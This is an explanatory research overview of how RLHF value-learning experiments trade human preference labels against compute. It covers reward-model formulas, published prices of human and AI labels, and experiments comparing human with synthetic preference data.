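# Trading compute against human feedback in value learning experiments

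## What is being traded, and how is the exchange rate measured?

Value learning means training an AI system to pursue what people want by inferring it from their judgements, choices or demonstrations, rather than from a rule a programmer wrote. For language models, the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

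Value learning experiments use both human judgement and computation, and up to a point a developer can substitute one for the other. A developer who is short of human judgements can use more computation by having a model write judgements instead, starting from a larger pretrained model, letting the model that grades responses run for longer, or sampling many responses and asking people only about the most informative ones. Experiments are needed to measure how much human judgement each of these replaces for a given amount of computation. Researchers should also account for computation when they compare methods, because two methods that use the same ten thousand human judgements may differ fiftyfold in the computation they use.

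Human time looked like the scarce input from the beginning. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score in full. One stated goal of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was therefore to use little human feedback. Its agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from those choices, and the agent trained on the network's rewards, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. (The conference abstract puts the figure at about 0.1%.)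 With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. No experiment with contractors took more than about five hours of human time.

### The pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the standard form of the language-model version. Lambert (2026) still treats it as the canonical recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although developers now add many more stages.

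Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text but does not reliably answer questions. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Next, the model produces several responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, learns to score responses in line with these rankings. Finally, the policy (the model being trained) answers another 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

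*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reasons for collecting comparisons when demonstrations already exist. Most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

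P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so each pair adds a loss of −log P(chosen over rejected). The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so pairwise labels can show which response is better but not whether either is good. The formula also understates how often people make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

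Policy optimisation maximises the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how different their probability distributions are. A reward model trained on a limited number of labels will overrate some responses, and without the penalty, optimisation tends to find them.

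### Where the labels go and where the compute goes

Human work enters this pipeline between pretraining and policy optimisation, when people write demonstrations and make comparisons. Pretraining needs neither, and policy optimisation runs on the reward model's scores. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) gives the training compute for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, imitating the demonstrations took 4.9, and PPO took 60. The two later stages together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

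That share has since grown. Lambert puts it at about 5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining) and expects it to keep rising. Much of the growth comes from tasks with checkable answers, which use no human labels, so it is little evidence of the resources needed to learn preferences. Still, we can no longer safely assume that compute is negligible after pretraining.

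Inference compute is the compute used to run a model rather than train it. Generating the responses that people compare takes inference compute. So does PPO, during which the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores each one. If a model replaces a person as judge, each judgment takes one or more model calls. A developer can also use inference compute after training, by sampling many responses and returning only the one with the highest score.

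Neither compute nor human feedback has a natural unit. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 33,000 prompts could yield anything from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise labels. Those pairs are far from independent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when all the pairs were shuffled together, so the team processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead. The number of labels can also grow much faster than the human time spent. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had shown people whole trajectories, but used less than ten times the human time, because they showed short clips, which are quick to judge.

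Feedback also varies in quality. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the Atari experiments, roughly 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 error-free labels (40% fewer) computed from the game's own score. This gives a sort of exchange rate between human and error-free labels.

### Curves of equal performance

Economists have a ready-made way to describe such trades. Let W(H, C) be the performance a method reaches with H human labels and C units of compute. W could be a win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer the model's response to a reference response. Now collect all the combinations of H and C that give the same W. They form a curve, and the exchange rate at any point on it is the curve's steepness there: how much extra compute makes up for the loss of one label. In symbols this marginal rate of substitution is

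(∂W/∂H) / (∂W/∂C)

or the gain from one more label divided by the gain from one more unit of compute.

The rate describes what is technically possible, and prices determine which point on the curve is cheapest. At that point, the marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices, here the price of a label divided by the price of a unit of compute. Osborne derives this condition for a firm with two inputs in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*. It means that the last dollar spent on labels must improve the result as much as the last dollar spent on compute. If the dollar spent on labels improves the result more, the developer should move money towards labels.

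This holds only where the curve is smooth and bends towards the origin, and the best mix contains some of both inputs. Osborne also works through the exceptions. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the firm buys only the cheaper one. If they work only in fixed proportions, such as one worker per machine, it buys them in that proportion whatever they cost.

Christiano and his co-authors compared the costs of compute and labels at the end of their 2017 paper. An Atari run used about $25 of compute, and its 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels already had diminishing returns, since even a method that needed no labels could have cut the total cost by only about 60%. Label and compute prices have changed a great deal since then, but the same argument applies at any prices.

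An invented example shows how the exchange rate behaves. Suppose a method falls short of perfect performance by

shortfall = H^(−1/2) + C^(−1/4)

so that more labels shrink the first term and more compute shrinks the second. With 10,000 labels and 10^8 units of compute, each term is 0.01 and the shortfall is 0.02. At that point one label is worth 20,000 units of compute.

If the developer halves the labels to 5,000, the label term rises to 0.0141. That leaves 0.0059 for the compute term, which requires about 8.5 times the original compute. Replacing the 5,000 labels takes an average of about 150,000 units of compute per label, and replacing the next one would take about 820,000. At 3,000 labels, the developer needs more than 1,000 times the original compute. At 2,500, the label term alone is 0.02, so no finite amount of compute can keep the total shortfall at 0.02.

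| Human labels | Compute needed for a shortfall of 0.02 (invented example) | Compute that replaces one more label |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^8 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 × 10^8 | 820,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 760 million |
| 2,500 | no finite amount | infinite |

Saying that one human label is worth a certain amount of compute is therefore incomplete without specifying the level of performance the curve represents and the point on the curve where the rate was measured. The rate can go to infinity, meaning that no amount of extra compute makes up for losing a label. Likewise, with less than one sixteenth of the original compute, no number of labels would keep the shortfall at 0.02.

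The formula is made up, but diminishing returns to compute have been observed in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to models' pass rate on held-out problems as training compute grows, and the curve flattens out at a ceiling. Pass rate doesn't measure human approval, so this result supports only the formula's general shape.

Measurements that vary both inputs at once are rarer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, observe that earlier research had not cleanly separated the effect of the amount of preference data from the effect of optimisation. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then optimised against each one to varying degrees. The gain grew roughly as

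√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the optimised policy has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The minimum in that formula makes this a case of fixed proportions. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation buys nothing and only more comparisons help, so the exchange rate there is infinite.

This isn't a real curve of labels against compute, because a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the comparisons instead of people, and K does not count operations. When the policy picks the best of N sampled responses, K is calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N, so each doubling of N adds only about 0.7. I still think the result is decent evidence that the wall in the invented example has a counterpart in practice.

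### What an experiment holds equal

Tracing a whole curve takes many training runs. Researchers usually only want to know which of two methods is better, and for that they have to choose how much compute and feedback to give both.

A label-matched comparison gives each method the same number of human labels but lets compute vary. One method may then use a larger reward model, call a judge twenty times per question or train for longer, and any gain from the extra compute will look like an advantage of the method. Under the invented formula, two runs of the same method with 10,000 labels each have shortfalls of 0.020 and 0.016 if the second gets 8.5 times the compute. Only evidence from real methods can show whether label-matched comparisons mislead researchers in practice.

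A dollar-matched comparison gives each method the same budget, however it is split, so one method can spend mostly on contractors and another mostly on processors. This comes closest to a developer's own decision, but the result holds only for the prices used. It also depends on which costs the experimenter counts. Pretraining is an enormous expense for the company that does it but adds no cost for a team that downloads the finished model. Development costs are also easy to forget. Lambert estimates that working out a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. A method that needs a lot of tuning but little compute afterward would look cheap or expensive depending on whether the experimenter counted the tuning.

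A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same amount of computation but lets the number and cost of human labels vary. The experimenter has to specify how computation is measured, because matching on operations, tokens, model calls or training steps can give different results. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. As *Large Language Models* notes, DPO generates no fresh answers during training, while PPO has to. PPO therefore does more computation when the two are matched on training steps. Matching them on operations gives DPO more steps, but these may not help if it has already learned what it can from the labelled pairs.

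## What do human labels, AI labels and compute cost?

Published prices for a human label range from under one cent to more than ten dollars. The low end comes from the 2017 Atari experiments, where a choice between two short clips would have cost about 0.7 cents at the US minimum wage. A lawyer comparing two long answers to a legal question takes many minutes and charges more per minute. The price of an AI label also varies, mostly with the length of the text and the model used.

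### Published prices

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, some on human labels and some on AI labels, and estimated in an appendix what each kind costs. For the human label they used Google Cloud's 2023 list price for annotation, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with two candidate summaries averages 304 words, which gives $0.67. For the AI label they used OpenAI's list price for GPT-4, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written (a token is a word or part of one). The judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, because the order can sway a model's choice. The cost was therefore

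2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

or about a twelfth of the human price.

Lee and colleagues estimated both prices but paid neither. Their human labels came from an existing OpenAI dataset, and Google's own PaLM 2 generated the AI labels. The estimates leave out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) presents the $0.67 estimate as what each label cost Lee's team.

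*Balancing the Budget* reports that its team paid $0.0011 per AI preference label on grade-school maths answers, based on GPT-4o's February 2025 price of $2.50 per million tokens.

A third pair of prices, in yuan, comes from *HRLAIF* (2024), which covers open-ended chat prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled a prompt with nine responses for ¥0.32. Human labelling cost ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators, or ¥2.1 per judgement. Each prompt yields 36 pairs, so an AI label cost less than ¥0.01, and a single human judgement cost about 240 times as much. (The paper also puts human labelling of a whole prompt at about ¥150, which doesn't match its own price per pair. Thirty-six pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227.)

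Lambert estimates that in 2026 a piece of human preference data costs around $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than $0.01. He names no task or source for these prices, and his example of a frontier model is GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, so the prices are best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

| Source | Date of prices | Task | Human label | AI label | Human price ÷ AI price | What the prices leave out |
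|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Comparing two short summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 | Annotator training, expert pay, AI set-up |
| *HRLAIF* | 2024 | Comparing chat responses | ¥2.1 | ¥0.009 | 240 | Human checks on the AI labels |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2025 | Grading maths answers (AI price only) | $0.67, borrowed from Lee | $0.0011 | 600 | Designing and testing the judge's prompt |
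| Lambert | 2026 | Not stated | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100 to over 1,000 | Contract and management costs |

### Why the gap has widened

The ratios of 12 and 1,000 come from different years and cover different purchases. Holding the task fixed is one way to separate the two effects. Lee's AI label used 1,782 tokens in all. At the $2.50 per million tokens that Raghavendra and colleagues quote, it would cost about $0.0045 instead of $0.057. With the human price still at $0.67, the ratio rises from 12 to about 150. Cheaper inference alone is therefore enough to push the ratio above the lower end of Lambert's range.

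It can't account for the upper end, because ten dollars is fifteen times $0.67 and annotators' wages have not risen fifteenfold since 2023. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 304 words in 76 seconds, so Google Cloud's price works out at roughly $32 an hour. In August 2026, a subsidiary of the labelling company Surge AI advertised $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm. The comparison is imprecise because these are wages, whereas Google's figure is a price to the customer. Still, the cost of an hour of a generalist's time seems to have changed much less than the price of a label.

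At $40 an hour, $1 buys 90 seconds of a generalist's time. At $100 an hour, $10 buys six minutes of a specialist's time. Both figures ignore the vendor's margin, which can be large. Contrary Research says Surge charges from 50% more than its competitors to ten times as much. A $10 label probably takes longer to produce than a $1 label and comes from a better-qualified person. An AI judge would also cost more on the longer task, since it would have more to read and might need to reason at length. Dividing the price of a specialist's label by the price of a quick AI label therefore exaggerates the price gap between human and AI labels.

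The ratio also depends on the choice of judge. *HRLAIF* reached a ratio of 240 by early 2024, before GPT-4o existed, because it used a cheaper model than GPT-4.

The price per label also leaves out much of what it takes to buy human data. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers have to book annotators for maths or coding weeks ahead, and they expect to discard a larger share of the early batches while they refine the instructions. If a team pays $1 per label and discards a third of them, each usable label costs $1.50. Preference labels work best on responses from the current family of models, so a delay in training can leave a team with outdated human labels, whereas an AI judge can label a new set of responses overnight.

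### Labels against the cost of a training run

*Balancing the Budget* compares the cost of annotating data with the cost of training on it. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, using LoRA, which reduces compute by training a small set of added weights. A run on 10,000 maths examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. The appendix lists the training cost as about $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, which is 17.5 times as much.

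The correction barely affects the comparison with human annotation. The appendix cites an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human annotation, which is at least 2,800 times the corrected cost of training on it. The correction matters more for AI labels. An AI label costs $0.0011, which is about six times the corrected training cost but 110 times the printed one.

A team pays for labels once but for compute on every run, so a sixfold difference in cost can disappear quickly. Ten thousand AI labels at that price cost $11, and by the seventh run on the same labels, the team has spent more on compute than on labelling. Ten thousand human labels at $0.67 each cost $6,700, and compute spending would take more than 3,800 runs to match that. *Balancing the Budget* involved over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, although many used far fewer than 10,000 examples.

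Compute was cheap in these experiments partly by design. Raghavendra and colleagues used only models under ten billion parameters so that they could ignore the cost of fine-tuning, and they chose cheap training methods such as DPO. The hour they timed was for training on a set of maths demonstrations. DPO would take longer because it processes two responses per example, and PPO on a much larger model would cost even more.

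### Do laboratories spend more on people than on compute?

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data is the larger expense at the frontier too. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, with the total reported compute cost of the final training runs for that year's leading models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2). The labelling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

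The two totals don't cover the same things. Revenue includes every label the companies sold, whoever bought it and whether or not it reached a finished model. Scale AI's customers, for example, included General Motors. Zhu and Kang say they count only the compute for runs that produced the released models, leaving out experiments and failed attempts. The ratio therefore includes wasted labels but not wasted training runs, which biases it upward. Vendors' revenue also leaves out annotators whom laboratories pay directly, which biases the ratio downward.

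Their growth figures seem less reliable. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the growth in labelling to Mercor. Contrary Research puts 2024 revenue at $870 million for Scale AI and $1.2 billion for Surge. If their combined revenue had grown 88-fold, the two companies would have earned only about $24 million together in 2023. That is hard to believe, so the 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

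Zhu and Kang also give two case studies, assuming that each human-labelled example costs $100. The reasoning model MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of training compute and 140,000 examples, so the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, so the data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the compute. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10 per example.

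A large enough error in the $100 price per example would reverse the result for MiniMax-M1, whose data costs more than its compute only if an example costs more than $3.57. For SkyRL-SQL the threshold is $0.60. Lambert's range for human preference data includes prices below $3.57, and AI labels cost far less than either threshold. Zhu and Kang concede that the $100 price applies if a person, rather than another model, labelled the example, and they don't establish that people labelled either dataset. Both compute figures also exclude the cost of pretraining the models that the two projects started from.

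Evidence from 2026 is much better for compute than for human data. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55% of revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the share rose to 58% in the third quarter. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

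The available figures for human data are mostly vendors' revenues, which Contrary Research collects. In mid-2026, annualized gross revenue was $2 billion at Mercor, $1 billion at Handshake's AI business and $500 million at micro1. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion brings the total to $4.7 billion. Anthropic alone was by then spending on compute at an annualized rate of almost $40 billion, more than eight times the four companies' combined revenue from all their customers.

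Contrary Research also reports an estimate from the head of Turing, another data vendor, that AI companies spend 10–20% as much on data as on compute. Turing has an interest in a high estimate, but this one is still far below 3.1 times. Anthropic's leaders have reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments for training agents. That would be a small fraction of the compute bill, and only part of it would pay for human judgement.

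On this evidence, leading laboratories do not now spend more on human data than on compute as a whole. This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's estimate, which covers only final runs, because a laboratory's compute bill also includes research and serving customers.

### Why a price ratio is not an exchange rate

At a price ratio of 150, one human label costs as much as 150 AI labels. The exchange rate is the number of AI labels needed to do the work of one human label, and it can't be determined from prices alone. If it is 10, switching to AI labels cuts the labelling bill by a factor of 15, but if it is 300, switching doubles the bill.

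AI labels can also become more useful without costing much more. In *HRLAIF*, a second AI labelling procedure raised the cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 and improved the labels' overall accuracy by 9.75%. This made each AI label a better substitute for a human one, while the ratio between their prices hardly changed.

*Balancing the Budget* shows the reverse case, in which prices change and the training results stay fixed. Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated the budgets for their Llama runs with the price of a demonstration ranging from one-fifth to ten times that of a preference label. The best split of the money shifted with the assumed prices. Demonstrations were worth buying mainly when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preference labels.

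Sometimes AI labels can't give an accurate enough estimate of human preferences, however many a developer collects. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but leaves the bias. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a developer wants to estimate that share. An AI judge that consistently leans towards A might put it at 68%, and would still be eight percentage points too high however many times the developer ran it. A poll of n people has a typical error of √(0.24/n), which is just under eight percentage points for 38 people. At $0.67 per answer, that poll would cost about $25.

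## How many human labels can AI labels replace?

In the best-controlled comparison so far, one AI label was as useful as one human label. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers from the same pairs of summaries, one using human labels and the other AI labels. People who compared their summaries preferred each summariser about half the time. Later experiments covered a wider range of budgets and got less clear results, partly because some of them changed the responses as well as the labels.

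### From a written instruction to a label

The labelling model needs no special training. Lee's team gave it a prompt that began with a description of the task and, in some versions, detailed criteria and a few worked examples. The text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, followed. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so that the model's next word would be its choice.

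A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers used those probabilities directly. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 60% for response A and 40% for response B. The researchers then swapped the order of the responses, asked again, and averaged the two results. If A gets 50% when it appears second, the final label is 55% for A.

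Researchers can also ask the model to explain which response is better, then add its explanation to the prompt before reading off the probabilities. This reasoning step consistently brought the labels closer to human ones, while detailed criteria and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

A reward model can then train on the 55% instead of a simple label for A, so close calls don't count as clear ones. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with the labelling model, which graded each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small labeller provided the labels for a reward model. Direct grading requires a call to the labeller for every response the policy produces.

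### Early comparisons

Anthropic introduced AI labels as a training method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), mainly to make an assistant less harmful. A model wrote a response, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and the revisions became training data. The model then produced pairs of responses, and an AI judge chose the one that better satisfied a principle. People still wrote the principles, and the reward model was trained on human labels as well as AI ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the study did not directly compare the two kinds of label.

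In one experiment, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a model trained only on demonstrations 71% of the time on summarisation and 63% on helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, and the differences between the two kinds of label were not statistically significant. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless, compared with 76% for human labels.

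Equal results from equal numbers of labels don't quite show that one AI label is worth one human label. If both policies had already learned all they could from the data, half as many labels of either kind might have given the same result. The AI labels also came from a much larger model than the policy, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's greater ability. The difference in size doesn't seem to have mattered much for summarisation, since a labeller the same size as the policy still achieved 68%.

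Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used AI labels in *AlpacaFarm* to find out cheaply which training methods work best. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). But its labels were so consistent that training on them didn't behave like training on human labels, so the team built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts and flipped a quarter of their labels at random. A thousand of these labels cost $6, one-fiftieth of the price of human labels.

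Dubois and colleagues found that training methods ranked in almost the same order with simulated labels as with 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 when only the models the team had trained itself were included. This is good evidence that AI labels can help researchers choose a method. The team did not set out to test whether AI labels produce models as good as those trained on human labels.

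### The same money on human or synthetic data

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI labels on equal budgets rather than in equal numbers. A developer who can buy a hundred AI labels for the price of one human label has little reason to buy the same number of each.

They trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters each (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The human data came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3, for which annotators compared assistants' responses under written guidelines, and OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

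For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model took on a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and wrote two responses to it. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, compared the two responses 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

Each base model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then trained on the pairs with DPO. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses from the human datasets. The win rates below are averages over two runs.

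Banerjee and colleagues priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, a synthetic conversation pair at $0.0102 and a synthetic summary pair at $0.0194. The same budget therefore bought far more synthetic pairs than human-labelled ones.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
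| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not run | not run |

On conversation, most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. On summarisation, most of the gain came within the first $100.

HelpSteer3 barely improved any of the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best with synthetic data.

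Qwen needed about 6,000 human-labelled pairs just to match the 41% win rate its summaries had before any training. Training on 230 pairs lowered the win rate to 20%. Even 12,000 pairs, costing $15,600, raised it to only 53%, well below its best result with synthetic data.

Human data also varied widely in quality. The preferences in SHP, another conversation dataset, are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. Training on it made all three models worse.

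### Testing the result

The main experiment has no human tier between $1,000 and $13,000, so the human and synthetic curves for Llama and Qwen could cross anywhere in that range. Synthetic data came close to its ceiling on conversation at $200 to $400, or about 20,000 to 39,000 pairs. Matching that took somewhere between 769 and 10,000 human pairs, so one human pair was worth roughly 2 to 51 synthetic pairs.

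A human pair costs as much as 127 synthetic ones, so synthetic data was the cheaper way to reach that level, regardless of where the crossing lies. Above the synthetic ceiling, no number of synthetic pairs can replace a human pair, at least for this generator and judge.

The $1.30 price is a loose estimate. It comes from dividing a labour cost of at least $60,000 by about 45,000 attempts by crowdworkers in one project to provoke harmful responses from a model. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. Lee and colleagues estimated a price of $0.67 for comparing two summaries. At that price, 10,000 pairs would cost $6,700, which is still more than 15 times the spending needed for synthetic data to approach its ceiling.

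The price of synthetic data could fall much further. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on conversation data and $2,112 of the $2,124 spent on summaries, because the judge compared every pair 32 times. A single comparison would have cut the cost to about $0.0005 per conversation pair and $0.0007 per summary pair, less than a twentieth of the actual cost. On average, 92% of the judge's votes on a conversation pair and 88% on a summary pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about nine times in ten. If that much extra noise were acceptable in training the models, conversation data that cost $100 would have cost about $5.

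Training compute was far from equal. Each run made two passes over its data in batches of 16. At $1,000, a model trained on synthetic conversations took about 12,000 steps in each stage of training, while one trained on human data took about 100. At $100, the model trained on human data took 10.

This matters little for the budget, because training on 98,000 pairs would probably add tens of dollars at the rental prices in *Balancing the Budget*. But it makes the small human tiers hard to interpret. 76 pairs may contain too little information to improve a model, or 10 steps may be too few to learn from them. More passes over the human data would have helped to separate these explanations.

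Some of the tiers have much closer numbers of pairs. For conversations, $13,000 buys about as many human pairs as $100 buys synthetic ones. For summaries, it buys about as many as $200 of synthetic data. Llama's summaries got worse between $300 and $1,000 of synthetic data, so it needed at most about 15,500 synthetic pairs to do its best. It did much worse with 10,000 human pairs, and the number of pairs probably explains little of that gap.

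The responses themselves may explain more of it. Lee's two summarisers used the same pairs, so only the labels differed. In Banerjee's experiment the prompts and responses differed too. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, whereas a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 wrote the synthetic ones. Each model began by imitating the preferred responses, and better-written responses would help at that stage regardless of who or what had picked them. The experiment therefore compares two complete datasets and doesn't directly measure the value of a human or AI label.

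The choice of judge may also have favoured synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked the judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own choices on 50 comparisons per task. On conversation, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge's agreement with them was 78% and 66%, and their agreement with each other was only 60%. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be off by 12 percentage points. A judge can also agree with people fairly often overall and still consistently favour models trained on another model's labels.

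This is a particular concern for summarisation because the prompt used to label the synthetic summaries shares much of its wording with the prompt used to score the trained models, including the criteria of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The scoring prompt also gives heavy weight to conciseness, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. To some extent, then, the synthetic labels trained the models to meet the scoring criteria. Lee used human evaluators, who saw no difference between human and AI labels from the same OpenAI dataset. The claim that human data never catches up on summarisation is therefore much less secure than the finding that synthetic data is better value on a small budget.

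### Why mixing the two can fail

Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. Even at 99%, the conversation mix contained 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones. No mix had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summaries did worse with the mixes than with either source alone, winning between 52% and 56% of the time.

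The comparison was slightly biased against mixing, because the synthetic benchmark was the best result from several budgets. But Lee and colleagues also found that combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone.

Pooling human and AI labels is likely to weight them badly. Each label counts equally, so the cheaper AI labels dominate because there are more of them. An even split of the money between human and synthetic conversations would have bought 127 synthetic pairs for every human one. Price would then determine how much each kind of label influences the model, although it has no bearing on how much a label ought to count.

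Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the weight that human labels should get. Their formula applies to a single training step. Let n be the number of human labels in the step and B the bias in the update that the AI labels recommend. Let S be the variance of the update from one human label, after removing the part that the AI labels can predict. With an unlimited supply of AI labels, the best weight for the human ones is

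B² / (B² + S/n)

More human labels or a more biased AI judge both increase this weight. The remaining squared error, after some rearrangement, is

S / (n + S/B²)

Without the AI labels' biased contribution it would be S/n. An unlimited supply of AI labels is therefore worth S/B² extra human labels.

In the previous section's hypothetical poll, 60% of people prefer response A, and an AI judge estimates the share at 68%. The bias is 0.08, so B² is 0.0064. One person's answer has a variance of 0.24, and a judge that always reports 68% predicts none of that variance. No matter how many AI labels are collected, they can then replace only about 38 human labels (0.24/0.0064). If the bias were two percentage points instead of eight, they could replace 600.

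A developer with answers from 1,000 people and 98,000 AI labels should give the human answers 96% of the weight. Pooling the two sets and counting every label equally would give the human answers 1%.

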